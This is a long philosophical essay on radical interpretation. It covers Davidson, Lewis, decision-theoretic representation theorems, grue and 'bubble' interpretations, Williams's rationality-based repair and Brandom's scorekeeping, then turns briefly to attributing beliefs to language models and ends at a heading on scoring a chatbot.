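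Davidson wanted to work out what people's words mean as well as what they believe and want. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, he rejected Ramsey's method because we have to describe the gambles to the person we are studying in a language we both already understand. Jeffrey's theory was more promising because it has no gambles. Davidson replaced its propositions with sentences of the person's own language. An interpreter could then observe which of two sentences a stranger would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means.

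To apply the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem, the interpreter also has to know how the sentences are logically related, for example that one is the negation of another. Davidson proposed to start by finding a single connective, the Sheffer stroke. For sentences X and Y, X|Y means "not both X and Y". We can define "not", "and" and "or" using the stroke alone. X|X means "not X", and X|(X|X) means "not both X and not X", which is always true.

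Jeffrey's theory shows why an interpreter might be able to identify the connective from a stranger's preferences. All sentences of the form X|(X|X) should have the same rank, since they are certain and the stranger would learn nothing from them. If the stranger would be pleased to learn X, then X should rank above those sentences and its negation, X|X, below them, because the utility of a certainty is an average of the utilities of X and X|X. An interpreter who finds a connective that behaves like this throughout the ranking has some reason to think it is the stroke.

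The interpreter could then use the theorem to work out how strongly the stranger believes each sentence, and so which sentences they hold true. Davidson took this as the evidence for deciding what the words mean. But if the theorem allows two pairs of functions, the evidence isn't settled. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of a speaker who has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two sentences on one pair, and 0.4 and 0.6 on another. If holding a sentence true means having a credence above 0.5, the speaker holds the first sentence true on one pair and the second on the other. An interpreter who tries to make the speaker's beliefs mostly correct could therefore reach different translations depending on which pair they started from.

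They also mention two difficulties with the starting point. Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out that the theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences. It is also hard to see how the interpreter knows that a stranger who picks one sentence over another wants it to be true, rather than simply believing it. If we couldn't tell these apart, we would face the problem of Ana's umbrella again from the start.

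### Three ways for a theorem to fail

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do what Lewis and Davidson supposedly needed it to do. Their interpreter starts out knowing all the physical facts about a woman called Karla, but nothing about her mind. A theorem is useful only if it leaves a single interpretation, applies to ordinary people like Karla and uses only information that the interpreter could have. They find that every existing theorem fails at least one of these conditions, which they call a trilemma.

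The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem therefore leaves Karla's beliefs underdetermined. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate this with two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and Karla will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with Copenhagen in place of London. Surely Karla could think one of these is more likely, but they claim that an interpreter who relied on Jeffrey's theory couldn't find out which.

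The problem is slightly less serious than this suggests. Apart from a change in the unit of utility, every rival pair comes from a method like the one behind the table, which multiplies each credence by a number that depends only on the proposition's utility. If Karla cares about her career but not about which city gets the snow, the two propositions have the same utility, so both credences are multiplied by the same number and their order can't change. The objection does work for propositions with different utilities, such as rain and dry weather for Ana, so preferences of Jeffrey's kind don't fix all of someone's beliefs.

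Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives a single credence function, but only under assumptions that no ordinary person could satisfy. For every possible consequence, Karla must be able to rank an act that would produce it whatever happened. If she thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act that would have the same result for her whether everyone dies or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but even two are hard to imagine. It is also implausible that Ana must have preferences about impossible acts to believe it will rain.

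Other theorems yield a single answer by using more information about the person. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions she is more confident in, and he denies that we can derive these from her preferences. An interpreter who had these facts would already know a good deal about her beliefs. Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine, to learning that if there is beef, there will be beer. It is hard to see what choice would show which conditional she would rather have true, since offering her chicken with wine or beef with beer would only show which meal she prefers.

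Davidson's interpreter could show Karla the sentences themselves, but would first need to know which of her words means "if". The Sheffer stroke doesn't help identify that word, because it can define only connectives that form sentences whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts, and Bradley's "if" isn't one of these.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that decision theorists didn't design these theorems for interpreting people from scratch, and that someone might discover a better theorem, though they think it would be foolhardy to count on it. A theorem with weak axioms applies to more people but lets us infer less about each of them, so it is hard to see how any theorem could avoid all three problems.

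### What Lewis needed

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on a representation theorem, and Lewis's text supports this reply. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis states the Rationalization Principle in terms of expected utility and recommends Jeffrey's book for its exposition of decision theory, but he doesn't use a representation theorem to justify the principle. He describes decision theory as a systematic account of platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also say Lewis suggested that we could learn someone's preferences from "raw behavior". In the passage they cite, he was only explaining that by "behaviour" he meant things like the movement of Karl's fingers, not Karl's signing a cheque.

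They had some reason to connect Lewis with the theorems. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that one source he and Davidson shared was the project of working out people's probabilities and utilities from their choices between gambles. But that project could have inspired Lewis's theory without being part of it.

Elliott points out that a decision theory requires less of a person than the theorems about it do. Jeffrey's theorem requires an enormous range of propositions, but a person who thought about only a few could still maximise expected utility as his theory describes. The axioms are sufficient for the theorem's conclusion, but Jeffrey himself noted that several of them require considerably more than his theory does. So on Lewis's view, Ana can believe that it will rain without satisfying Savage's axioms, or even all of Jeffrey's, and without being perfectly rational.

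Elliott also doubts that we can read preferences directly from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, and his second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him rather than stop. But if he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and so he would stop. Losing an option would give him new evidence, which would change what he preferred. To infer anything from his choice, we have to consider what he learned as well as what he could do.

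This is why Lewis's principle concerns what people would do after seeing different evidence, as well as what they would choose from different sets of options. Lewis also wanted to consider other members of Karl's kind. In his 1983 postscript to "Radical Interpretation", he admitted that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way".

These replies answer the charge that Lewis's theory doesn't apply to ordinary people, but they don't remove the underdetermination. We still can't decide between the two pairs in the table by finding out what Ana would do after different evidence. On Lewis's principle, what Ana does after any evidence E depends on how the utilities of propositions of the form "Ana does B, and E is true" compare. The recipe keeps all propositions in the same order, including these, so if one pair fits what Ana would do after every possible course of evidence, the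 other does too. The drops in the street let us decide between our original two explanations only because we assumed that going back for the umbrella lowered her utility by 5 on both. The recipe can change the utilities of nuisances like that too.

This wouldn't have surprised Lewis. In another passage that Elliott quotes, he expects principles of fit to underdetermine content "very badly", which is why he added presumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and want. These presumptions might favour one of the pairs. For example, if it has rained on about half the mornings like this one in Ana's life, a credence of 0.5 is more reasonable than 0.4.

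Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that to use such a presumption, the interpreter would first have to know what Ana took her experiences to show and what she believed before she had them. Elliott answers that we can work out her experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, much as we solve several equations at once. He considers an interpretation on which someone is always certain that her only option is whatever she then does. Her behaviour could never count against this interpretation, since the only option she recognises is trivially the best one. But this would be a very strange belief to hold after an ordinary life, so we can rule it out without first knowing exactly what she has experienced.

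This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but a set of equations can still have more than one solution. Lewis thought some indeterminacy was acceptable if the person's own attitudes were confused, as with the desires of a compulsive thief. He could perhaps say there is no fact about whether Ana's credence in rain is exactly 0.4 or 0.5. It would be harder for him to say the same about whether she thinks rain is less likely than dry weather, because she may have a clear opinion about that.

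## Choosing between interpretations that fit equally well

Even if we could find out exactly how likely Ana thinks rain is, her behaviour would leave open what she thinks about things she will never see or touch. For example, two interpretations can give the same explanation of what she does with her umbrella but attribute different beliefs about the stars to her.

### Grue emeralds

Ana has seen a few dozen emeralds, all green, and we would normally say she expects other emeralds to be green too. We can describe a rival interpretation using the word "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about evidence. Suppose that here we call a thing grue if it is green and Ana sees it at some point in her life, or if it is blue and she never sees it. Every emerald she has seen was grue as well as green. On the rival interpretation, she expects all emeralds to be grue, so she thinks the ones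 she will never see are blue.

We can't test this by showing her another emerald, because then she would have seen it. (Goodman's own definition used a date, so we could wait for the date to pass and see whether a green emerald surprised her.) Her other choices don't help either. Suppose she asks a shop to post an emerald to her cousin. We would say she thinks the stone is green and wants her cousin to have a green one. On the rival interpretation, she thinks it is blue but wants her cousin to have a grue one, which in this case means a blue one. She would place the order on either interpretation, because the odd desire compensates for the odd belief.

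In *New Work*, Lewis gives a general method for constructing such rivals. Two possible worlds count as equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Lewis's test of fit depends only on the total credence of each group of equivalent worlds and the average utility within the group, so swapping the credences and utilities of two equivalent worlds doesn't make the fit any worse. Any ordinary world has equivalents in which everything the subject never observes is horrible, so these swaps can turn a sensible interpretation of Ana into one on which she hopes to live in such a world.

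### Karl in a bubble

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, worked out the recipe in detail. In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes in a box on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. On the ordinary reading, Karl wants money and believes he lives in a world like ours. On the bubble reading, he believes he lives in a region exactly like his part of our world, with nothing outside it. He wants to be rich in a world of that kind and doesn't care what happens in a world like ours.

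The table gives some made-up numbers for the two readings.

| Possible world | Credence, ordinary reading | Utility, ordinary reading | Credence, bubble reading | Utility, bubble reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like ours; Karl hits the seesaw and gets the money | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bubble; Karl hits the seesaw and gets the money | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Like ours; Karl does nothing and stays poor | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
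| Bubble; Karl does nothing and stays poor | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

On both readings, the expected utility of hitting the seesaw is (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.5, or 9.8, and the expected utility of doing nothing is 0. But on the bubble reading, Karl is 98% sure that nothing exists outside his region. New evidence won't help us choose between the readings, because everything Karl perceives would look the same from inside a bubble.

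The table exchanges the ordinary world and the bubble for both of Karl's options. Lewis thought we could exchange any two equivalent worlds on their own. Williams found that this works in Jeffrey's decision theory but not in causal decision theory, which Lewis preferred. Causal decision theory uses Karl's overall credence in the bubble to evaluate either act, because an act isn't better merely for being a sign that the world is a good one. If we exchange only the two worlds where he hits the seesaw, that credence becomes 0.5, and the expected utility of hitting the seesaw drops to 5. If we exchange both pairs, the expected utility stays at 9.8, so the puzzle still arises, though in a slightly different version from Lewis's.

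The bubble has to contain whatever Karl perceives or directly does. While he sits in a windowless room, it might end at the walls. If he looks at the stars, it may have to be enormous, but it still ends somewhere. If we think people directly perceive only their own sensations, the bubble shrinks to Karl himself.

Ramsey's gambles would distinguish the interpretations if Karl could bet on anything at all. But Williams points out that ordinary people can't choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri collapses. Even if God offered to arrange it, Karl would have to indicate his choice with some gesture. That gesture would be his direct action, and we could explain it by what he wants inside the bubble.

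If an interpretation only had to fit Karl's behaviour and evidence to be correct, there would be no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about the rest of the universe, and the same would be true of us.

### Breaking the tie

Davidson's principle of charity was to choose the interpretation that makes the subject mostly right. In an early statement that Lewis quotes, he looked for a theory on which the subject is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by our own standards. By this rule, we should take Ana to believe that unseen emeralds are green and Karl to believe that the universe extends beyond his experience, because both beliefs are true.

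The rule works less well for people who have had misleading evidence. Suppose Tom has only seen emeralds in a museum where the lighting made them look blue. He probably thinks emeralds are blue, but a rule that favours true beliefs counts against attributing that belief to him. Davidson's considered view was more flexible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he wanted to make people intelligible and allowed that attributing a false belief sometimes makes better sense of what someone does.

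Lewis's 1974 version of charity starts from the subject's life. A single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly from our experiences to our beliefs, and from Karl's experiences to his. A single set of basic values, combined with our beliefs, should also give roughly our desires, and combined with Karl's beliefs, roughly his. Lewis says "roughly" because training makes a difference: Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel. By this rule, Tom is mistaken about emeralds, as we would be in his place. Ana expects green ones, and Karl believes in a world beyond the horizon.

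This rule has a gap because it takes our own beliefs for granted. The bubble reading fits us just as well as it fits Karl. If we all believed in bubbles, a single way of learning could still lead from our experiences to our beliefs and from Karl's to his. To rule out bubbles for everyone, we need some limits that don't depend on comparing people.

Lewis's later principles of humanity include such limits, and Elliott finds three kinds in his work. Some concern basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. A basic desire for a saucer of mud, for instance, would be unintelligible. Others concern prior plausibility, or how credible someone finds a hypothesis before getting any evidence. The rest concern how natural the contents of beliefs and desires are.

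| Limit | Ana and the grue emeralds | Karl and the bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Basic desires | She is unlikely to want, for its own sake, that her cousin's stone be grue | He is unlikely to care about money only if nothing exists outside his region |
| Prior plausibility | She is unlikely to think that a stone's colour depends on whether she will ever see it | He is unlikely to think that the universe stops where his experience does |
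| Natural contents | Green is a more natural property than grue | A boundary around whatever one man happens to perceive is an unnatural one |

Lewis called a property "natural" to the extent that the things that have it really resemble one another. He illustrates this with Kripke's puzzle about quaddition, a function that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds a certain limit. Someone who has only added small numbers has done nothing to show that they weren't quadding. Lewis answers that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Someone could still intend to quadd, but it would take a deliberate effort.

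Many later writers treated naturalness as the centre of Lewis's view. Elliott thinks this is a distraction, and Karl's table partly supports him, because the other two limits already count against both strange readings. Williams adds that naturalness is hard to apply to thoughts unless they have word-like parts to which we can assign one property or another. The credences and utilities in the table have no such parts.

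All these limits are presumptions that evidence can override. If a man asks for a saucer of mud every morning, we will suppose he thinks it is good for his stomach. If he keeps asking after he stops believing this, and we can find no other purpose, we may have to accept that he wants the mud for its own sake.

### Discovering attitudes or imposing our own

Lewis expected someone to object that any claim about what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion. He replied by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. His reply is fair, since we have no other standards, but it doesn't show that our conclusions about Karl are true.

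Lewis's account of what the words mean gives a better answer. Elliott explains that for Davidson, to have certain beliefs just is to be someone who has them according to the principles of interpretation. For Lewis, the principles describe part of folk psychology, and folk psychology defines "belief". If the ordinary word already excludes bizarre contents when a sensible alternative fits equally well, then in rejecting the bubble reading we are only using the word correctly, and we add nothing of our own to Karl. Naturalness depends even less on our outlook, because Lewis thought that green things resemble one another whether or not anybody has opinions about them.

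Elliott also compares the principles of humanity to the choice of a unit and a zero point for temperature, which makes them look more like conventions. If they are conventions, they are about which states to call beliefs, and it can still be a fact that Karl's states meet them.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, the traditional worry that we might be wrong about the external world couldn't arise. McGinn thinks this is absurd. The objection has less force against Lewis, because under his rule we should attribute enormous errors to someone who has been enormously deceived.

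### How much indeterminacy to accept

A question is underdetermined if the evidence and the rules allow more than one answer, and indeterminate if there is no fact about which answer is right. Willard Van Orman Quine argued that translation is indeterminate, because rival translations of a language could fit everything its speakers were disposed to say. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees and tables. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quine replied that accepting a theory of the physical world settles the facts about trees, but two translators who accept the same theory can still disagree about what a speaker means. Quine thought that physical facts are the only ones there are, so he concluded that neither translator is right. He thought charity was useful for making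 conversation go smoothly, but not that it revealed the correct translation.

Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it harmless. He imagined someone who calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by the word and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought no fact would decide between these readings, and that we need only choose one and stick to it, as we do with temperature scales. His comparison seems reasonable when the difference in belief and the difference in meaning cancel out. The bubble reading is harder to accept as a change of scale, because nothing about Karl's words makes up for the difference.

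Dennett agreed with Quine that two interpretations could predict a person equally well and still differ, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. He thought this would hardly ever happen, just as it is possible but very hard to write a crossword with two complete solutions. This is plausible if we have to construct rival interpretations piece by piece. But Lewis's recipe automatically turns any good interpretation into a bad one, so we can't dismiss bubble interpretations as an unlikely coincidence.

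Lewis tolerated the least indeterminacy. He accepted it when no interpretation satisfies all the rules and several compromises are equally good. But he denied that two perfect solutions could assign different beliefs and desires. A proof that the known constraints allow this would show, he wrote in 1974, "that we have not yet found all the constraints". In 1983 he himself proved that fit alone allows it, and concluded that there must be further constraints.

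Lewis suggested that if several interpretations still tie for best, we could attribute only the attitudes they all share. A bolder option is to attribute every attitude that any of them includes. Karl would then believe both that there are distant stars and that there are none, so the cautious option seems better.

Lewis's refusal is understandable, because we are more certain that we can think about the stars than that any theory of interpretation is complete. But if we may keep adding rules until we get the answer we want, we need an independent reason to believe the rules.

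### Williams's repair

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, tries to supply a reason to choose one interpretation over others that fit equally well. He builds up an interpretation in two stages. First, perceptions and intentions get their contents from their functions, much as the metal strip in a thermostat represents a temperature because its function is to bend at that temperature. Then the correct interpretation of the beliefs and desires that lie between perception and intention is the one that makes the agent most rational.

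For Williams, rationality requires responsiveness to reasons as well as consistency. On the bubble reading, Karl's beliefs and desires are consistent and give him good reason to hit the seesaw. But someone with Karl's evidence has no good reason to believe that nothing exists beyond his surroundings. The ordinary reading makes him more responsive to reasons, so Williams counts it as correct. Similarly, twisted properties such as grue can't provide good explanations, so we would make Ana a worse reasoner if we took her to generalise about grue things. Williams thus explains why natural contents should have an advantage, whereas Lewis had simply built that advantage into folk psychology.

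Imogen Dickie objects with a case in which even ordinary properties explain nothing. Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. But a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it likes, and their colour has nothing to do with it. If redness explains nothing in Sally's world, it is unclear why it would be more rational for her to think about redness than about some twisted alternative. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) answers that Sally reasons well from misleading data. Her explanation is false but still good, because redness is the kind of property that explains things in normal worlds.

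Chalmers suggested that we might not need the richer notion of rationality. If perception already represents ordinary spatial relations, and Karl's spatial thoughts get their contents from perception, then they are about ordinary space and the bubble reading is wrong. Williams doubts this, because a twisted relation could match an ordinary one everywhere Karl has been and differ only elsewhere. Whatever gives perception the function of detecting the ordinary relation would equally give it the function of detecting the twisted one. We could even stretch the bubble to include the surroundings of all Karl's ancestors.

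Williams takes facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as basic. If there are such facts, they don't depend on the interpreter's outlook. Anyone who thinks that standards of justification are themselves part of a human outlook will say that the same problem arises for those standards. His approach also risks making people seem more rational than they are. A gambler who bets more after every loss may believe that his luck is due to change, and we shouldn't instead attribute to him a sensible taste for large bets just because that makes him look more rational. Lewis's modest standard, which requires only that people make reasonable sense, leaves more room for mistakes.

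### A life unlike any of ours

It is much harder to say what we would believe and want if we had lived an octopus's life. Elliott notes that folk psychology is a tool for everyday use, and that Lewis didn't expect it to settle much about rare cases. A desire for mud might make perfect sense for a creature that lives in it.

Williams's theory can apply to thinkers that don't live human lives, but it relies on standards of rationality that philosophers developed with people in mind. Williams says that to make similar predictions about an alien, we would need either an account of its psychological structure and of alien rationality, or a theory of rationality that assumes nothing about the thinker. We don't yet have any of these. In his reply to critics, Williams says we should interpret a creature that thinks in maps by assigning it maps, and one that thinks in something like sentences by assigning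 contents to the parts of those sentences. This helps us choose the form of the contents, but we still have to decide what would be reasonable for that creature to think.

This can leave a lot open for a language model that takes in and produces only text, because its bubble need reach no further than the text. Suppose a model gives "umbrella" a high probability after a forecast of rain. We could say that it expects rain, or that it has expectations only about which words come next. We would reject the idea that Ana cares only about words, since hardly anyone who had been soaked would care only about words. But the model has never got wet, and its developers trained it to predict words, so wanting only to get the next word right might be quite intelligible in a system with that history.

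The presumption against unnatural contents may carry over better to computer systems, because it concerns properties in the world rather than the thinker's life. But it could mislead us if training had made a system sensitive to a complicated mixture of features that we have no word for. We would then be inclined to mistake that mixture for the nearest property that seems natural to us.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) concludes that if several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy all the constraints on interpreting an AI agent, then even a running log of its thoughts will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. Attributing attitudes to the agent would then be a useful heuristic relative to an interpreter, not a way to discover what it thinks. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to reject interpretationism or justify constraints on rationality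 or behaviour strict enough to leave only one set.

The bubble case suggests that requiring stricter consistency wouldn't be enough, because Karl is already perfectly consistent on the bubble reading. The constraints would have to cover which hypotheses are plausible before any evidence and which basic desires make sense. These are the hardest constraints to justify for an AI agent, but an interpreter doesn't need them for every attribution. If an agent compares the prices of ten flights and buys the cheapest, every acceptable interpretation may imply that it was looking for the lowest price on the list, even if only some imply that it has beliefs about aeroplanes.

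## Attributing beliefs through conversation

We can ask Ana whether she thinks rain is less likely than dry weather. Her answer may quickly settle the question, even though no amount of watching when she carries an umbrella could. She can also tell us what she thinks about things her other behaviour left open, such as the stars or emeralds she will never see.

But Ana's answer helps only if we know what her words mean. Someone who insists that she expects unseen emeralds to be grue can add that she means grue by "green", and then everything she says about emeralds fits this interpretation too. What people say depends on what they mean as well as what they believe, so although speech gives us more evidence, we also have to work out what the words mean.

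In *On Saying That* (1968), Davidson gives an example in which it is hard to separate what a speaker believes from what his words mean. A man says that there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, and we might conclude that he has an absurd belief. Then he adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that its juice tastes pleasant, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes more sensible to suppose that he has an ordinary belief about oranges and uses the word "hippopotamus" oddly.

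### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson's interpreter starts with facts about which sentences a stranger holds true, and when. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. If a stranger nods firmly at "Es regnet", we can tell that she accepts it even if we speak no German.

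The interpreter's goal is a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in the stranger's language, meaning the circumstances in which each would be true. A list won't do, because people understand countless sentences they have never heard before. For this reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought the theory should be compositional, so that the meaning of a sentence comes from its parts. The interpreter could proceed like this:

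1. Record when the stranger holds each sentence true. For example, she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her, and not otherwise.
2. Assume, as charity recommends, that she is usually right about things in plain view. This holds her beliefs steady while we work on her words. If she believes that it is raining when it is, we can guess that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.
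3. Look for parts that recur. Perhaps "der Schnee" refers to snow and "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together these guesses give the truth condition of "Der Schnee ist weiss", and each also helps with other sentences.
4. Compare what the whole theory implies with everything the stranger holds true, and revise whichever guesses will improve the overall fit.

Suppose a speaker holds "Es regnet" true on a sunny afternoon while a garden sprinkler is spraying the window. She may use "regnet" for any falling water, or she may have mistaken the sprinkler for rain. We can show her the sprinkler. If she takes the sentence back, she probably had a false belief, and we can keep our guess that "regnet" refers to rain. If she stands by it, we should reconsider what the word means, along with our interpretation of every other sentence that contains it.

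Revising the theory as a whole also rules out some interpretations that are right only by luck. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is correct that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But an interpreter who thought that "Schnee" referred to grass would expect the stranger to use the word for lawns, and would have to revise the theory when the stranger didn't.

Other strange theories pass every test. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so the same sentences are true. Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless too. That is reasonable if we only want to know which sentences someone accepts, but we would normally say a person planning a holiday in Rome is thinking about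 Rome, not an area 100 miles south of it.

### Two speakers and a table

The interpreter first links "Es regnet" to rain, but rain is only one of the sentence's causes. Light reflected by the rain also reaches the stranger's eyes, and nerves carry signals to her brain. James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, traces one of Davidson's later ideas to his long debate with Quine about which cause matters. Quine chose the nearest cause, the stimulation of the senses, while Davidson chose the objects and events that both people can observe.

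Davidson came to think this was more than a convenient choice for interpreters. In his example, a child learns to say "table" when there is a table nearby. We find the tables similar, and we find the child's responses similar. If we draw one line from the child towards the cause of her response and another from ourselves towards the cause of ours, the lines cross at the table, not at anyone's eyes. Davidson thought if the child were alone, nothing would make her response a response to tables rather than to patterns of light.

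Davidson used the term "triangulation" for two creatures responding to the same object and to each other's responses. He thought that this interaction itself gives words their content. In a passage that James quotes in *Triangulating Triangulation*, Davidson denies that triangulation is just "one person grasping a meaning already there".

Davidson's other argument concerns mistakes. If a lone creature reacts to a bush the way it reacts to cows, we could say either that it made a mistake or that its response was never about cows in particular. Two creatures that usually react together will notice when only one reacts, and this makes it possible to think that one of them is wrong. Davidson held that having beliefs requires understanding that they could be false, and that we get this understanding only from communicating. On his view, animals without language have no beliefs.

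These arguments prove less than Davidson wanted. When two people look at a table, their responses have other causes in common, such as the lamp that lights it, and the table is also a piece of furniture and a brown object. A second viewpoint therefore narrows down what a response is about but still leaves more than one possibility. A castaway who bites into a stone, thinking it is bread, could also discover the mistake alone. It is hard to see why recognising it should take two people, though Davidson might say that the castaway is only surprised.

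Triangulation might also seem to limit a creature's thoughts to things its interpreter can notice. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* rejects a similar limit with the example of creatures much like us who see ultraviolet colours as bees do. We wouldn't deny that they have beliefs about those colours just because our eyes can't detect them. Triangulation is more convincing as an account of how children learn their first words than as a condition for having any beliefs.

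### Brandom's score

Robert Brandom also thinks that only speakers have beliefs in the full sense, but he starts from speakers' obligations to one another. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as changing everyone's obligations. If Ana asserts that the shop is shut, she commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it. She has to give a reason if someone reasonably challenges her, and other people may repeat the claim on her authority.

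On Brandom's account, attributing a belief to Ana means recording that she has a commitment, judging whether she is entitled to it, and holding her to its consequences. He calls this scorekeeping, a term he takes from Lewis, who had compared conversation to baseball. Each participant keeps their own score for everyone in the conversation, including themselves, and unlike in baseball, no score is official.

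Brandom gives the example of a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot reliably detects red things, but it doesn't treat a thing's being red as a reason to call it coloured, or as a reason not to call it green. Brandom concludes that the parrot has no belief that anything is red.

Suppose Ana still doesn't know that her neighbour Tom sets the crossword under the name "Magpie", but her friend Leila does. The table gives Leila's score after each remark in a short conversation.

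| Remark | Ana is committed to | Ana is entitled to | Leila is committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana says that Magpie is in Spain | Magpie is in Spain | Magpie is in Spain | Tom is Magpie |
| 2. Leila asks how she knows | Magpie is in Spain | Nothing, until she answers | Tom is Magpie |
| 3. Ana says that Magpie's note in today's paper was written in Spain | Magpie is in Spain; the note is from Spain | Both claims | Tom is Magpie |
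| 4. Leila checks the paper and says that the page is a reprint from last year | Magpie is in Spain; the note is from Spain | Only that the note is from Spain | Tom is Magpie; the page is a reprint |
| 5. Ana says that they could ask Tom, who is in his garden next door | Magpie is in Spain; the note is from Spain; Tom is next door | The note is from Spain; Tom is next door | Tom is Magpie; the page is a reprint; Tom is next door |
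| 6. Leila says that Tom is Magpie | The same three claims, until she replies | The same two claims | The same three claims, the first now openly |

We normally accept what people tell us until we have a reason to question it, so Ana doesn't have to prove her first claim before she makes it. After the fourth remark, she is no longer entitled to the claim, but she is still committed to it because she hasn't withdrawn it.

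After the fifth remark, Leila looks out of the window and agrees that Tom is there. She now treats Ana as knowing that he is next door. For Brandom, to say that someone knows something is to attribute a commitment to them, judge them entitled to it, and share it. But Leila also thinks that Tom is Magpie, so by her score Ana is committed to the same man being both next door and in Spain. Ana couldn't have noticed this conflict before Leila told her that Tom is Magpie. Now Ana has to give up her claim that Magpie is in Spain, reject what Leila told her, or doubt what she saw.

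Brandom uses these differences between scores to explain two ways of reporting a belief. After the first remark, Leila could say, "Ana believes that Magpie is in Spain," using words that Ana would accept. She could also say, "Ana believes of Tom that he is in Spain." Here Leila is responsible for the name "Tom", which might baffle Ana. Both reports describe the same commitment and differ only in whose other commitments we use to state it.

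If Leila wants to predict what Ana will say about the crossword, she needs to report Ana's belief in Ana's terms. If she wants to find Tom and thinks Ana may be right, she needs to report it in her own terms. Lewis made a similar distinction about Karl, who sees Bernard without recognising him, but he explained the second kind of report by how Karl is connected to Bernard. Brandom explains it by who is responsible for the words.

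But commitment isn't quite what we ordinarily call belief. Juliet has committed herself to the claim that athletes are as capable as her other students, yet few people in the study by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel said that she believed it. People are also committed to consequences they have never thought of, just as a borrower owes interest before working out how much. We can't tell from a commitment what Juliet will do, or from a debt what the borrower will do. Brandom preferred to talk about commitments because "belief" can mean either what a person would acknowledge or everything that follows from it.

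Explaining beliefs through scorekeeping may also be circular. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes Williams's complaint about Dennett that if each person's beliefs depend on an interpreter's perspective, and that perspective consists partly of more attitudes, the explanation will be circular. Ana's commitments seem to depend on Leila's score in the same way. Brandom answers that scorekeeping is first of all something people do, by accepting claims, challenging them and criticising one another, and needn't begin with beliefs about beliefs. This avoids the simplest form of circularity, though he still has to explain what makes one person's score better than another's.

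### How attribution shapes people

Leila kept track of Ana's beliefs and also changed them, by pointing out the reprint and telling her about Tom. In *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), Victoria McGeer argues that folk psychology serves in large part to regulate how we think and act. Children learn how someone with a given belief or desire ought to behave. Other people correct them when they don't behave that way, and eventually they correct themselves. If Ana tells Tom that she expects a storm and then sets off in sandals, he will ask what she is doing. Because she knows this, she is more likely to put her boots on.

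McGeer thinks this also helps explain why we usually trust what people say about their own minds. When Ana says she intends to arrive at six, she can make her statement true by turning up then, so she is doing more than reporting something she has observed in herself.

Tadeusz Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* (2013) begins with the problem that countless combinations of beliefs and desires fit anything a person does. Zawidzki doubts that people could cooperate as easily as they do if they had to work out each other's attitudes from scratch. He argues that imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make members of a group alike, so their simple guesses about one another are usually right.

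We might object that Tom can't hold Ana to her beliefs unless he already has some idea what they are. Zawidzki can reply that shaping starts with simpler abilities, such as copying what others do and noticing what they are trying to get. His account is less helpful with the bubble. Karl would have said and done the same things whether he believed in a bubble or the wider universe, so nobody could ever have corrected him for believing in the bubble. Shaping explains why we can interpret each other quickly, but not why one of two interpretations that fit all the same behaviour is correct.

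McGeer and Zawidzki can accept the functionalist definition of belief. If people try to live up to the platitudes of folk psychology, that may be one reason the platitudes are true of them.

### Scoring a chatbot

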